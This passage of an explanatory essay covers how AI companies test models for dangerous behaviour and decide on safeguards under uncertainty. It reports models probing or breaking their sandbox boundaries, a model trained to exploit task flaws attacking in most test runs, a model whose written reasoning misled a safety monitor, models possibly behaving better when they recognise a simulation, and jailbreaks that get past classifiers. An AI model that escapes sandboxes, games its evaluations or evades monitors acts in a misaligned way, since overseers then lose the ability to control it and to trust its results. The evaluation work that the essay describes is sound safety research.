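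The comparison with Mythos 5 is firmer, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did much better than Mythos 5 in a second test. That test used ordinary software and data tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The second test also shows that the problem was not confined to cybersecurity exercises.

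The two newer models do better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but the ranking of the other models is less certain because it depends on the test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in all these tests, yet in its own figures for the sandbox test, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate, at 70%. In the capture-the-flag test, Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of only 27%.

In a third test, Anthropic recreated parts of an attack involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. None of the eight released Claude models it tested carried out the attack. On its own, this result could mean that the models are unwilling or that the test can't elicit the behaviour. But Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, and this version attacked in 38% of runs. The test can therefore detect at least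 one kind of dangerous model, which makes the released models' results stronger evidence of safety. A model that was dangerous for another reason, or that behaved better because it recognised the simulation, might still pass.

A difference too small to detect can still matter. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with some early exercises in respecting boundaries and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The original tests showed only that any difference was too small for them to distinguish from noise, not that the two versions were equally safe.

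Monitoring can produce false reassurance in the same way. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Until the researchers tested the monitor on a known attack, they could not have told from a lack of flags whether a model was behaving well or its reasoning had misled the monitor.

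## How firm must a finding be before someone acts on it?

Companies have to decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, even when their tests cannot show whether it is dangerous. How much evidence they need depends on the consequences of being too cautious or not cautious enough.

The simplest rule for such decisions comes from weather forecasting. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI system that forecasts the weather, describes a user who can pay C to prepare for bad weather, and who loses L if bad weather comes and the user has not prepared. If the probability of bad weather is p, not preparing costs p × L on average. Preparing is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

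p > C/L

How firm a finding must be depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would avert a $50 million loss. It is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above a threshold of 1/50, or 2%. An evaluation that narrows the probability only to between 5% and 40% is very imprecise, but it settles the choice because the whole range is above 2%. A range of 1.5% to 2.5% is far more precise but doesn't settle it, because the threshold falls inside the range. If the safeguard cost $10 million, the threshold would be 20%, and the range from 5% to 40% would no longer settle the choice.

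Doctors face the same problem. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat a patient for malaria, which can kill quickly, even when malaria is not very probable, but want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the standard medical version of the rule, in which the threshold is H/(H + B), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the net benefit of treating a sick one. If H is 1 and B is 49, the threshold is again 2%.

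For an AI safeguard, L in this rule is only the loss that the safeguard averts, so if it stops half of all misuse, L is 25 instead of 50 and the threshold doubles to 4%. Ability tests estimate the chance that a model could help someone do harm, but harm occurs only if someone tries and succeeds. If the chance of that is one in ten, a loss of 50 counts as 5, and the safeguard is worth its cost once the chance that the model has the ability exceeds 20%. Nobody knows these figures precisely for a biological attack, but rough ones may be enough. If the estimated loss is 10,000 times the cost and the estimate is ten times too high, the correct threshold is still only 0.1%.

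### When another test is worth its cost

When the range of probabilities includes the threshold, someone still has to choose. The average loss from doing nothing is proportional to the probability p, so the immediate choice depends only on the best single estimate of p. If that estimate is 4%, doing nothing leads to an average loss of 2, compared with 1 for the safeguard, so the safeguard is the better choice. The width of the range matters when deciding whether to test further before choosing.

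Another test is worth running only if one of its possible results would change the decision. The table shows what a clean result would do in three cases, assuming the 2% threshold and a test that falsely flags 10% of harmless models.

| Chance of danger before the test | Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a clean result | Decision after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
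| 4% | 80% | 0.9% | drop the safeguard |
| 4% | 50% | 2.3% | keep it |
| 20% | 80% | 5.3% | keep it |

In the last two rows, the company keeps the safeguard whatever the test result, so the test has no value for this decision, even if it is free. In the first row, the test is useful because the company pays for the safeguard only after an alarm, which happens 12.8% of the time. It misses a real danger 0.8% of the time. Its average cost is 0.128 × 1 + 0.008 × 50, or 0.53, compared with 1 if it adopts the safeguard without testing. The test is worth running if the test and the delay together cost less than 0.47.

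This gives two thresholds, as in Pauker and colleagues' 1980 model for doctors. According to *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a doctor should neither test nor treat when a disease is improbable enough, treat without testing when it is probable enough, and test only in between. If the better test in the table costs 0.1, it is worth running when the chance of danger is between about 0.5% and 7.5%.

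Delay is often the bigger problem. While a company waits for results, it faces the risk if it releases the model without the safeguard, and it loses the model's benefits if it holds the model back. Releasing the model with the safeguard on during the test avoids both problems, and the delay then adds only the cost of running the safeguard.

Results can also arrive too late. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk, but found that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. If a study finds a danger, the result is still useful because newer models are probably at least as capable, but a finding of no danger soon loses its value.

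### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. The company's policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. But it explained at the time that the policy also required the safeguards for any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below that threshold, so uncertainty about a model's abilities was enough to require them.

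The evidence on whether Opus 4 raises the risk of biological weapons was mixed. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Opus 4 without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% without Opus 4 and 63% with it, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

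The result was on the acceptable side of the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger. That was sensible, since both averages had a margin of 13 points either way. If the first group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.9. The upper threshold was of little use, because even perfect scores with Opus 4 would have been only four times the first group's average. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

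Anthropic's other tests did not settle the matter either:

- On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have counted against the danger and a score above 80% in favour of it. With five attempts at each, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.
- Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its line. Anthropic considered the manual grading unreliable.
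- Deloitte's specialists found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding.

These results all concerned written plans, designs and answers, and Anthropic was unsure how far such gains carry over to real attempts. Ho and Berg, of Epoch AI, asked exactly how the company got from its tests to its decision. Anthropic needed only enough doubt about Opus 4's safety to justify the safeguards, so it could act even though the tests do not show that the model was dangerous.

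The safeguards had modest drawbacks. The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists their drawbacks as moderate extra computing and some wrongly blocked requests. Vetted users can get exemptions, and Anthropic reserved the right to switch the safeguards off if it found that the model did not need them. The benefit was uncertain because outside testers had found a few jailbreaks that might still work. A safeguard that people can often get around prevents less of the loss, which raises the threshold for adopting it.

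### OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the model as having "High" biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this level.

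The tests again gave mixed results. The model did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. It did better than most experts with PhDs on questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print, but so did the other models OpenAI tested. The research group SecureBio gave it ten very difficult biology questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. With so few questions, a model no better than o3 would do that well about one time in twenty.

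Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly speed up people who already had laboratory experience. But they expected beginners to still need practical skills, and they found errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models had already been close to the "High" level, so several small improvements could carry a model past it without any single one looking important. If a test can detect only gains of ten points or more, five successive gains of four points would each go unnoticed, although together they add 20 points. A company that compares each new model only with the last one may therefore never see a reason to act, so it should also compare each model with a fixed standard.

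Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said he could not be sure the model would enable a novice, but that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then classified GPT-5 the same way, again without definitive evidence.

Both companies' decisions follow from the cost-loss rule if the safeguards impose little burden and the possible harm is enormous. The decisions are not evidence that the models were dangerous. Anyone who cites the "High" label as proof that ChatGPT agent could help a novice build a weapon is claiming more than OpenAI did.

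### What happens near an exact limit

Most companies' safety frameworks describe dangerous levels of capability in words, but a few use numbers. xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores, and the coding company Magic also uses benchmark thresholds (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The report adds that the frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published a universally accepted set of thresholds for cyberattacks, and recommends combining several types of evaluation.

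An exact limit is easy to check, but it produces arbitrary verdicts for models close to it. Suppose a rule restricts any model that scores above 50% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The standard error is about 5 points. A model with a true success rate of 48% will score above 50% about 31% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 52% will score below 50% equally often. A company that could run the test three times with fresh tasks and report only the lowest score would get the second model below 50% about two thirds of the time.

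The rule could instead clear models that score below 40%, restrict those that score above 60%, and require further tests for those in between. The model with a true rate of 52% would then be cleared less than 1% of the time. But both models would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so this rule would postpone most of the difficult decisions, and someone would have to pay for better tests.

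Without better tests, unresolved cases accumulate. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests alone do not make a strong case that the risk is high. It calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It also found its preset capability levels much harder to apply than it had expected.

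A safety margin gives a clear answer in every case, but at the expense of harmless models. If the rule restricts every model that scores 40% or more, the model at 52% will almost never escape, but the rule will also restrict the model at 48% about 95% of the time. With 400 tasks instead of 100, a margin of 5 points would give the same protection as a margin of 10. More tasks cannot replace the part of the margin that covers poor elicitation. (A wide margin was also what allowed METR to judge GPT-5 safe in 2025 despite large errors in its measurements.)

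Several indicators can do better than one if their errors are independent. Suppose each of five indicators flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones.

| When the rule restricts a model | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Any indicator gives an alarm | almost 100% | 41% |
| At least two do | 99% | 8% |
| All five do | 33% | almost none |

If the five indicators always err together, all three rules catch 80% and restrict 10%, as a single indicator would. Five written tests of biological knowledge are probably closer to that case than to the one in the table. Using many indicators also makes it easier for a company to decide after the fact which ones count.

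### Numbers in European law

For that reason, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the European Union's requirement that companies define measurable risk tiers in advance instead of using their discretion around the time of release. The requirement is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code also requires a safety margin to allow for poor elicitation, improvements after the test, and people getting around the safeguards. But the code sets no size for the margin beyond saying that it should be appropriate to the risk, so a company can argue for a narrow one.

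The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can measure this number fairly well, and it avoids most of the noise in benchmark scores, but it is only a rough guide to danger. When the Commission published the code in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the chapter warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, though they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models. They suggested raising the threshold, adding criteria based on capability, and giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

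Such a number works best as a quick first filter for deciding which models need closer examination. An unnecessary examination does far less harm than an unnecessary ban, so many more false alarms are acceptable at this stage than in a decision to ban a model.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed to a danger that arrives quickly. In the report's 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applies the evidence dilemma to state policy.

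People who want to wait for better evidence can object that the cost-loss rule seems to justify almost any restriction if the possible loss is large enough. If the loss is a million times the cost, the threshold is one in a million, and by the rule of three, evaluators would need about three million clean trials to get below it. In practice, no test could justify lifting the restriction. Restrictions also harm people, such as a biologist who cannot get help with a vaccine, and C should include those harms.

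Those who want to act early argue that firm evidence may come only after the harm, or after the models have changed. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, which makes this concern more pressing. A government that needs two years to write a law cannot wait until a danger is certain if models may change drastically in that time.

The disagreement is smaller when the choice is among several measures instead of just a ban or nothing. Suppose a danger would cause a loss of 50 if real, and a company has three possible responses. Each row of the table compares a response with the one above it, and the first row compares monitoring with doing nothing.

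| Response | Total cost | Loss averted if the danger is real | Probability at which the extra cost is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor how people use the model | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Also filter dangerous topics | 1 | 40 | 3% |
| Do not release the model | 10 | 50 | 90% |

Compared with doing nothing, withholding the model looks worthwhile if the probability of harm is at least 20% (10 divided by 50). But monitoring and filtering together already avert most of the loss. Withholding the model as well would add a cost of 9 to avert a further loss of 10, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is at least 90%. Weak evidence can therefore justify a cheap measure but not every stricter one. Someone who proposes a ban has to show both that the danger is possible and how much more loss the ban would avert than monitoring and filtering already do.

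The cost of acting also explains why Anthropic could act on evidence that did not persuade others. It says that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost, but that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for industry-wide action. Industry-wide rules cost more and affect companies and governments that may judge the danger differently. In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the industry.

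Reversible measures need less evidence because a mistake does less harm. If a filter proves unnecessary, the company can remove it and has lost only the cost of running it until then. Staged access works similarly. The EU's code suggests limiting a model to vetted users at first and widening access as monitoring results come in, so each stage produces evidence for the next.

Publishing a model's weights is different, because nobody can recall them and users can remove many of the safeguards. In the example, the company cannot monitor or filter the use of published weights, so it can only publish or withhold them. It should withhold them once the probability of danger exceeds 20%, not 90%. It therefore needs stronger evidence of safety to publish the weights than to offer the same model through its own service.

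A measure introduced as reversible may still become permanent. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards as provisional, and nine months later it was still strengthening them. It had good reason to, since newer models were more capable, but the same reasoning could justify keeping any precaution indefinitely. A company or regulator can guard against this by stating, when it introduces a measure, which test result would justify removing it and when it will review the measure.
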